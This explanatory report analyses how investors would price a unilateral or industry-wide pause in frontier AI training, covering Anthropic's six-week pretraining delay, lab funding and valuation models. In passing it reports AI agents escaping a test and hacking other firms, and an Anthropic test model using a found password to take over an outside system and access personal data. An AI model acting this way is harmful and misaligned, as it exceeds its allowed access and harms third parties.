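# Unilateral and industry-wide AI pauses: how investors would price each

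## What an AI pause is, who pays for the labs, and how investors set a price

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop or delay in training or releasing more capable AI models. Only a few companies could make a pause that matters. These frontier labs, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day, include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and some smaller or newer rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers and campaigners have urged these companies for years to slow down until safety work catches up. A common reply is that a frontier lab spends billions of dollars a year, a good part of which may come from investors, and they may go elsewhere if the lab pauses while its rivals continue. If all the labs paused together, investors would have nowhere else in the industry to go, but they might decide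 the whole industry is worth less.

### What stops, and who stops

A lab builds a model in stages and can pause at any of them. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts are scored. The lab then uses the model internally, increasingly for research into the next model, and eventually releases it to customers.

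The best-documented pause to date is Anthropic's delay of pretraining for its next model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved this pretraining from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay will last at least six weeks and was not prompted by an incident. Its main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its alignment (the fit between what the model does and what people want of it). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), while its current models stay on sale.

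OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 mainly affected later training. It came after the company's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other firms, and OpenAI had resumed by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. A pause can also cover internal use. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes an Anthropic rule that bars any new frontier-advancing model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It also reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at spotting misuse. Freedom Bunker is a repost site with a hostile slant, and the Associated Press report that WPXI carried mentions neither measure, so the release hold in particular deserves some caution.

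For an investor, holding back a finished model is quite different from delaying pretraining. In the first case, the lab has already paid for the model and forgoes sales immediately. In the second, it forgoes no sales until the next model would have reached customers, perhaps many months later, and it may be able to postpone some of the spending.

In his essay, Amodei argues that the AI industry should pace development, which means slowing improvements in capabilities without stopping development. He does not call this a pause, and he considers "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable.

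Pauses also differ by who takes part. In a unilateral pause, one lab stops while its rivals continue, as Anthropic did in November. In a coordinated pause, several labs stop together, either by agreement or because a law requires it. A lab can also make a conditional pledge, promising to pause only if named rivals verifiably do the same. WPXI reports that Amodei proposes a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Governments can also act against a single company. thezvi's *AI #173* recounts how the White House shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on a Friday evening.

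That shutdown affected products already on the market, whereas a lab that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, with the Claude models as the main source. Rai's *Anthropic IPO* reports that annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times in September that current models would stay available to customers during an industry pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth.

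That seems right for a few weeks. Over a longer period, it depends on what rivals release, since customers can switch. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Costs also continue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO at $83 per share* reports that Anthropic expects to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the next 12 months under agreements it has already signed.

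### Who pays for the labs

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, which sold 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81.3 billion. The seven founders sold 23.6 million of those shares for themselves, so the company itself raised about $79.4 billion before fees. Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and others were to buy a further $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors.

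The share price still matters to Anthropic after the sale, because the company has committed to roughly $900 billion of computing costs over the coming years and may well need to sell more shares. If a pause lowered the price, the existing owners would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $50 billion, for example, takes about 3.3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion but 5% of one worth $1 trillion.

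OpenAI remains private and raises money in rounds, negotiating a valuation with a group of investors each time. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the title is in Singapore dollars) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. Amazon's commitment includes $35 billion that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence.

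In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but the round did not close on those terms. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion of a round of up to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The following week CNBC put the amount at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. After Anthropic's listing, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest and extending its deadline. Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* relays that account and adds that OpenAI has moved its own listing to the first half of 2027 and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate of loss,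 OpenAI will probably need more money from investors soon.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, can pay for its Gemini models out of search advertising and cloud computing, and Meta can pay for its models out of advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Neither has to persuade investors to back an AI lab as such, though shareholders can sell if they dislike how the money is spent. xAI has merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

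The Straits Times points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from some of the same venture funds, cloud companies and chip suppliers. A fund that owns part of both has less reason to mind when customers leave one for the other.

### Where prices appear

Listed shares show investors' reaction soonest, because buyers and sellers continually set a new price while the exchange is open. Alphabet's and Meta's shares trade as actively as Anthropic's, but a pause at Google's AI lab would be only one influence on Alphabet's share price, which also reflects the value of search, YouTube and cloud services.

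Anthropic's valuation depends on whether it counts stock options and restricted stock. The $1.5 trillion at the IPO includes them; without them, Rai gives about $1.1 trillion. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) uses the smaller share count and puts the company at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04. The shares had gained 46% since the IPO, but comparing $1.58 trillion with $1.5 trillion would suggest a gain of only 5%.

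Private funding rounds set a new price only occasionally. OpenAI's official valuation stayed at $852 billion from March until November, then rose to $1.25 trillion in one step, so those two figures can't show how investors judged the company's pause in the summer. Informal estimates from prospective buyers are more frequent but vary widely. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November.

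Employees and early investors in a private company sometimes resell their shares, and those sales also imply a valuation. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a $380 billion valuation. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* cites the head of Forge Global, a marketplace for such shares, as saying that resales implied nearly $1 trillion within three months. The gap may reflect a fast change in opinion, or only a small supply of shares. Private companies often restrict resales, and the trades need not become public.

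Prices of derivatives, contracts whose value follows the value of something else, move even faster and rest on even less trading. Protos describes one on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that let traders bet on Anthropic's valuation before the listing without owning any shares. A cap limited open positions to $7.5 million, less than a thousandth of one percent of the company's estimated value. The contract traded 13.6% above its own reference price, and over one 48-hour stretch traders betting on a rise paid the other side more than 15% of the size of their positions. Such a price reflects the contract's fees and limits at least as much as traders' views of Anthropic.

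When none of these gives usable information, observers look at the share prices of related companies. AI shares fell on 14 September after lab leaders called for a slowdown. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded then, so the nearest substitutes were chipmakers and SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI.

### What goes into a price

In principle a share is worth the present value of the profits that investors expect the company to earn for its owners. Present value is the sum today that investors would accept in place of a later sum, given the return they demand for waiting and for risk. That yearly return is the discount rate. With an expected profit P in each year and a discount rate r,

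value = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Take a discount rate of 12%, which is only an illustration, and a profit of $100 that slips by one year:

- Due in five years: $100 / 1.12⁵ = $56.74
- Due in six years: $100 / 1.12⁶ = $50.66

Delaying a profit by one year lowers its present value by 10.7%, whatever year it was originally due, because each year of waiting divides the value by 1.12. If all future profits slipped by six weeks, their present value would fall by about 1.3%.

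These figures assume that the profits are delayed but not reduced. They could be reduced if rivals win customers in the meantime and keep them. Costs may also stay on schedule while revenue is delayed. Suppose a lab's future revenue is worth $100 today and its committed costs $80, which leaves a value of $20. If the revenue arrives a year late and the costs don't change, the value of the revenue falls by 10.7% to $89.29, and the value of the lab falls by more than half, to $9.29.

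Amodei made a similar point in February, though about growth forecasts rather than pauses. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes him as saying that if a lab buys computing power for a boom that arrives a year late, "then you go bankrupt". Fortune (2026) also reports that he wondered whether trillions in revenue would follow highly capable models after one year, two years or conceivably five, and six weeks is short compared with that range.

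Nobody can observe expected profits directly. Investors are still working out how to value Anthropic because it has only a short record of revenue and profit, according to the Reuters report in The Standard (2026). A modest change in their views about the distant future can therefore move the price a lot.

### What an event study measures

An event study is the standard method for estimating what a piece of news did to a share price. The analyst takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the news, often 100 days or more, and works out how the share usually moves with the market. That relationship gives the return to expect on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the remainder:

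abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. Suppose β is 1.5 and α is zero, and on the day a lab announces a pause, the market rises 1% and the lab's share rises 6%. The expected return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 4.5%.

The significance of a 4.5% abnormal return depends on how much the share's return varies on days without news. If its daily standard deviation, a measure of typical scatter, is 4%, then 4.5% is not unusual. Researchers address this problem by averaging over many similar announcements. With 16 independent announcements, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1%, and an average abnormal return of 4.5% would be hard to dismiss. However, listed frontier labs have paused far fewer than 16 times.

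Anthropic's share price reaction is especially hard to interpret. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, but they had traded for only six sessions before that, far too few to establish what is normal. They were also volatile in those sessions. On the first day they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. They closed below $83 on 25 November and at $91.88 on 27 November, the next session after the Thanksgiving holiday, a gain of more than 10% before Amodei had announced anything. Swings on this scale are common after very large listings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist in which more than half of 32 such companies lost at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading.

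An event study also cannot separate the effect of an announcement from that of other news on the same day, known as a confounding event. Nor does it pick up what investors already expected. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's record, notes that the company's first safety policy, of September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that in June 2026 the company publicly favoured having the option of a temporary pause. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower for that reason. Anyone who bought at $83 could have known all this, so part of any cost of a pause may have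 been in the price from the start.

The right benchmark depends on whether one lab pauses or all of them do. To see whether money moved from a lab that paused to its rivals, an analyst should compare their returns on the same day. That comparison would miss nearly all of the effect of a coordinated pause. If every AI share fell 5%, each would show an abnormal return of about zero against an index of AI shares, and the loss would appear only against a broader market. Even a broad index contains many AI companies (Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December), so measuring against it would still understate the loss.

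## The view that a lab which pauses alone loses its investors

If a lab's shares fall on the day it pauses while its rivals' shares rise, investors have probably concluded that the rivals will end up ahead. People who expect this reaction argue that rivals would catch up during the pause and some of the lab's customers and staff would leave. Investors would therefore lower their forecasts of its revenue and want better terms before putting in more money. The lab would then buy less computing power than if it had not paused, its next model would arrive later or be weaker, and it would fall further behind. On this view, even a short pause could do lasting damage, because each loss would cause the next.

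### From a lost lead to less computing power

The early steps are plausible for Anthropic. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before it filed for its IPO, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and can cut back or stop buying, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, citing Reuters. Two such customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

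Customers also seem able to switch models fairly easily. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). Anthropic warns that the big cloud providers have competing models and could favour them in pricing and placement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A customer may therefore be able to change models without changing supplier. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models (which anyone can download and modify) handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so developers may have moved their cheaper work first.

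Customers move to the newest Claude model when one is available. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, most would presumably keep using the current model until a rival offered something clearly better, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that revenue would collapse. The main danger of a pause is that it gives rivals more time to release a better model.

The summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much value a lab can lose by falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', though he also mentions a data-retention problem and claims that demand is seasonally weak in summer. Shareholders had floated a valuation of $2 trillion in mid-August, but by late October expectations were around $1.5 trillion. TechCentral.ie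 attributes that fall to slower growth, but AI shares in general had also fallen in September. According to thezvi, prediction markets marked Anthropic down only about 4% after news of its third-quarter revenue, and he thinks traders already knew its models had been comparing less well.

There is less evidence about staff. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. A falling share price makes shares less attractive as pay, and some researchers may want to work wherever the most capable model is being built. But others leave because their lab is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

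A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and borrowing may cost more too. thezvi puts Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade, and the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%. An extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion of new debt would cost $500 million a year.

The lab would then have less to spend on computing power, for which it already competes with much richer companies. According to Rai, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't secure enough computing power. Several of its suppliers, including Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, build rival models and could use any capacity that Anthropic gave up.

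### A pause of six weeks and a pause of six months

If a lab has a three-month lead over its closest rival, and both improve at the same speed when they are working, each month the lab pauses alone shortens its lead by a month. A six-week pause would cut the lead to a month and a half, and a six-month pause would put the lab three months behind.

The argument adds a feedback to this. Suppose that each month of lead brings in enough extra money and computing power for the leader to gain a further k months on its rival every month. If L is the lead when the pause ends, then

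lead after 12 months = L × (1 + k)¹²

A negative L means the lab is behind, in which case the feedback helps its rival. The table gives the lead in months a year later for three illustrative values of k. It leaves out any feedback during the pause.

| Strength of feedback | No pause | Six-week pause | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| k = 0.02 | 3.8 | 1.9 | −3.8 |
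| k = 0.10 | 9.4 | 4.7 | −9.4 |

The lab starts with a three-month lead, so after a six-week pause it is still ahead and the feedback still works in its favour, though less strongly than before. After a six-month pause it is behind, and the feedback works against it. The feedback reverses when the pause lasts as long as the lead.

The size of the loss depends on the strength of the feedback, k. When feedback is weak (k = 0.02), the six-week pause reduces the lab's lead by 1.9 months after a year, not much more than the length of the pause. The reduction grows to 4.7 months, more than three times the length of the pause, when feedback is strong (k = 0.10).

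The assumption that a lab loses a month of lead for each month it pauses probably overstates the loss from a delay in pretraining, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. It would understate the loss if many of them left.

### Which investors can move their money

Investors can shift existing holdings or new money from a lab that pauses to one that does not, but they differ a lot in how quickly they can do either.

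Owners of listed shares can sell whenever the exchange is open. Anthropic had roughly 13 billion shares in early December, going by its valuation and share price, and it sold 980 million, or about 7.5%, in the IPO. The owners of that 7.5% therefore did most of the trading that set a price for the rest. When they sell, no cash leaves Anthropic, because another investor buys the shares. But if their selling lowers the share price, that hurts the company when it sells new shares or pays its staff in them.

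For a private lab, the backers of the next funding round have more power, because they can wait, offer a lower valuation or invest elsewhere without having to sell anything. Other companies are also looking for capital. When Anthropic first filed to go public, analysts doubted that investors had the appetite for two major AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Google and Meta are also seeking new capital for data centres. Even money already promised can depend on progress. A long pause could delay both of the events that would release most of Amazon's commitment to OpenAI.

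Other investors have to wait to sell. In a lock-up, existing shareholders promise the banks running an IPO that they won't sell for a set period, often about six months. The shares that Anthropic agreed to sell privately to its business partners fall outside the banks' lock-up, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. But those shares are unregistered, and American rules generally require buyers of unregistered shares to wait before reselling them to the public, so the partners probably couldn't have sold on the exchange during the first weeks of Anthropic's pause. Holders of stakes in a private company may have to wait longer, until the company lists or permits a resale.

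Shareholders who dislike a pause at Anthropic can't easily vote it down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus filed on 26 October, the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has duties to other people affected by its conduct, which gives the board a legal reason to accept some loss for safety. Shareholders therefore have few ways to object other than selling, so the pressure on Anthropic would come mainly through its share price.

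### Fixed bills and the need for new money

A lower share price would do little harm to a lab that never needed to raise money again. The argument therefore holds only if the lab has bills that its revenue can't cover, and computing contracts are by far the largest of these.

Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That averages about $8.2 billion every six weeks and $35 billion every six months. 24 Chasa, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion, or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, reaches its full rate of about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, according to the Hindustan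 Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is in the middle of Anthropic's six-week delay. During the delay, the company can use the capacity to serve customers or for safety research, so the money isn't wasted, but the delay does little to reduce the bill.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, depends mostly on how much customers use its models from month to month. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns that growing more slowly than it expects could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

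Anthropic's profit margin is thin enough for a modest drop in revenue to matter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of short-term computing power turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. If it had been 10% lower with the same costs, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times as large.

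However, Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. With the proceeds of the IPO and the sale to business partners, that comes to about $237 billion before fees, ignoring anything else the company has earned or spent since June. That would cover more than three years of computing bills at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue.

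Anthropic's bills will probably grow, and over many years it may well have to raise more money from investors. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that the company leaves out of its total. Anthropic also warns that it may need new financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). But no investor could force it to end a pause of six weeks, or even six months, by refusing to invest more.

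The same pause would be riskier for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI has heavy operating losses and has not finished its funding round, so investors would be deciding whether to back it while its rivals were catching up.

### What Anthropic has said and done about pausing alone

Anthropic's leaders have made parts of this argument. In August 2025 Amodei spoke of "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, a researcher, led the company's public case in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic argued that month in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front. That claim is about competition between labs, and it could be true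 even if the pausing lab's investors were happy to wait.

Anthropic still held this position in the autumn, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. It would admit outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of its plan for pacing development depended on the whole industry taking part. Five weeks after filing the prospectus, it unilaterally delayed pretraining. Its leaders may have changed their minds, or they may have thought a six-week delay was too short to change which lab was ahead.

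Anthropic's first safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, set out tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model would need before release. It also committed the company to pause if safeguards fell behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, this commitment was the only part of the policy that really bound the company. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic replaced it with published safety goals, which the company calls ambitious but not binding, along with regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

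The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it led the frontier and there were a material risk of catastrophe. The first condition fits the example above, because a lab with a lead can give up some of it and stay in front, while a lab already behind will fall further back. That condition also means the policy would not call for a pause if Anthropic were slightly behind in a close race, however dangerous its models were.

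Critics connect the change to money, since Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month. The timing is suggestive, but the longer history doesn't fit well with the idea that investors punish a promise to pause. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise, and its valuation rose almost a hundredfold while the promise was in force. Investors may have approved of the promise, or they may never have expected Anthropic to keep it. Weaker commitments didn't seem to trouble them either. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the valuation kept rising.

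Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take them, TechCentral.ie reports. It also says that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. In an earlier draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said this work competes with computing power and talent for limited funds, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Together, these passages describe the first half of the argument, that safety measures can slow a lab down and a slower lab can lose business.

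But the company also warns of the opposite danger, that it might discover a harmful capability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). The IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. An entry on Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence that the company considers the risk likely.

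### Whether a few weeks can cost a lasting lead

The weakest step in the argument is the one from a few weeks of delay to a permanent loss. If the feedback were strong, a leading lab's lead should grow. In the example, a lab with a three-month lead and k = 0.10 would be more than nine months ahead a year later. But according to TechCentral.ie, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long.

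Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's were impressive. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a month later thezvi judged it clearly the best model available. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $10 billion in October. The company had fallen behind and seems to have recovered within a few months, which suggests that k is small, or that something else, such as rivals copying a leader's methods, offsets it. This is only one case, and Anthropic was working at full speed throughout, so a lab that had stopped might have taken longer to recover.

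Existing customers also seem to have stayed. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. That figure could hide some departures, and spending on AI rose very fast that year, but it makes it unlikely that customers were rushing to leave whenever a rival moved ahead.

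A six-month pause would be riskier, partly because open models could overtake the lab's own. Open models trail the best closed models by only about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that TechCentral.ie cites. If a frontier lab released nothing better for six months, typical open models would catch up after about four months and be about two months ahead by the end. Many of them are also cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A six-week gap in releases would use up only about a third of the four-month lead. These effects would also come later if the lab delayed pretraining, since it may have other models ready to release in the meantime.

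The best reason to worry about even six weeks is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. thezvi reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A better model would then speed up research on the next one directly, without the lab having to win customers or raise money first. In the example, k could become much larger than anything the labs have experienced, and investors could infer little from how short past leads were. These are also the models that Anthropic most wants to slow down. Dagens PS reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it explained that its call for a slower pace concerned models able to automate AI research fully. If such models are close, a lone pause may hurt a lab most when its safety case for pausing is strongest.

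## The view that investors can tolerate or reward a lab that pauses alone

Before it listed, Anthropic told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to make the weights harder to steal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Some investors may have offered less for the shares because of the delay, but it didn't stop them from investing.

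Investors have some reasons to be patient with a lab that pauses alone. It can keep selling its current models and postpone part of its spending. Its caution might prevent a disaster that would cost shareholders more than the pause, and business customers may pay extra for a supplier they trust. Investors who own shares in several labs may also offset losses on the paused lab with gains on the others.

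### Sales that continue and spending that waits

In June, Anthropic spoke in favour of a possible industry pause. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, called this "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. He was imagining a pause that competitors joined, but Anthropic's sales would also continue if it paused alone.

The timing of Anthropic's product releases helps make a pause tolerable to investors. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay. Models less than six months old bring in most of its revenue, and these two won't reach that age until May 2027. Anthropic tells investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and testing adds more time. A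 model that started pretraining in November might not have reached customers much before May anyway, so most of the lost sales would probably come after May.

Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They include over half of the Fortune 500 (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026). But five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one could hurt the company (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

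A lab that releases nothing new also has to sell an ageing model while prices fall. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan argues that total spending on AI wouldn't shrink even after a 90% price cut, as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. That is reassuring for the industry, but a paused lab benefits only if customers keep choosing its models.

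Anthropic began its delay from a comfortable position. In late October, thezvi expected Opus 5.5 to remain the best model at least until OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models. Investors may be less patient if either new version outperforms Opus 5.5 during the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

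Postponing spending makes a delay cheaper for a lab, but it can't make the delay profitable if the model is worth more than it costs. Suppose a lab is about to spend $10 billion on a model that will bring in sales with a present value of $50 billion. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, delaying both by six weeks lowers the present value of the spending by $130 million and of the sales by $650 million, leaving the lab $520 million worse off.

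The delay could pay for itself if it prevented an expensive mistake. If there were a 10% chance that a flaw would force the lab to retrain the model for another $10 billion, and six weeks of safety work halved that chance, the lab would save $500 million on average, nearly enough to cover the loss from the delay.

Anthropic can't postpone much of its spending, because it must pay for most of its computing power even if that power goes unused. A pause might still let it buy less short-term capacity.

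A longer pause would give Anthropic more room to cut costs. Muppidi and Hirsch report that from 2027 it can cancel its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, it would still owe about $9.3 billion for the notice period, and it would have less capacity when it resumed training.

### How much risk a pause would have to remove

A pause could also be worth its cost if it reduced the risk of a ruinous event, such as the theft of a model, a huge lawsuit or a shutdown ordered by the government. Anthropic has already had a warning. NDTV reported that during a cybersecurity test, an early version of one Anthropic model found a stored password, took control of an outside party's system and accessed someone's personal data. The company told those affected and suspended some of its tests.

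Suppose a lab earns the same profit P every year until a ruinous event ends the business. If r is the discount rate and h is the chance of that event in any year, then

value = P / (r + h)

This assumes that the lab collects each year's profit before the event can happen. If a pause permanently lowers profit by 5%, the value stays the same only if r + h also falls by 5%. The yearly chance of ruin must therefore fall by

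0.05 × (r + h)

With a discount rate of 12% and a 2% yearly chance of ruin, the pause would have to lower that chance by 0.7 percentage points, to 1.3%. The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Yearly chance of ruin before the pause | Chance that would offset a 5% loss | Share of the risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Impossible | More than all of it |
| 1% | 0.35% | 65% |
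| 2% | 1.30% | 35% |
| 5% | 4.15% | 17% |

The argument works best for investors who already think the lab is in serious danger. For those who put the yearly risk below about 0.6%, no safety improvement could make up for a 5% loss. A growing lab needs a smaller reduction in risk, because more of its value comes from later years that it must survive to reach. If profits grow 6% a year, lowering the risk from 2% to about 1.6% is enough.

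The reduction in risk also has to last. If a 2% risk disappeared for only a year and then returned, the lab's value would rise by less than 2%. Six weeks of extra work can have a lasting effect if it improves security or training methods. Anthropic's staff changes may do more. Nolan reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, on top of the more than 100 it is moving now. But those people would otherwise be improving its models, so moving them could slow the company long after the pause ends.

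Investors may think the risk of ruin is low, given what the labs have survived so far. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and the White House shut down two Claude models, yet investors later valued each lab at more than $1 trillion. These cases suggest that only a much worse incident would ruin a lab, but investors can learn little from them about how often such incidents will happen.

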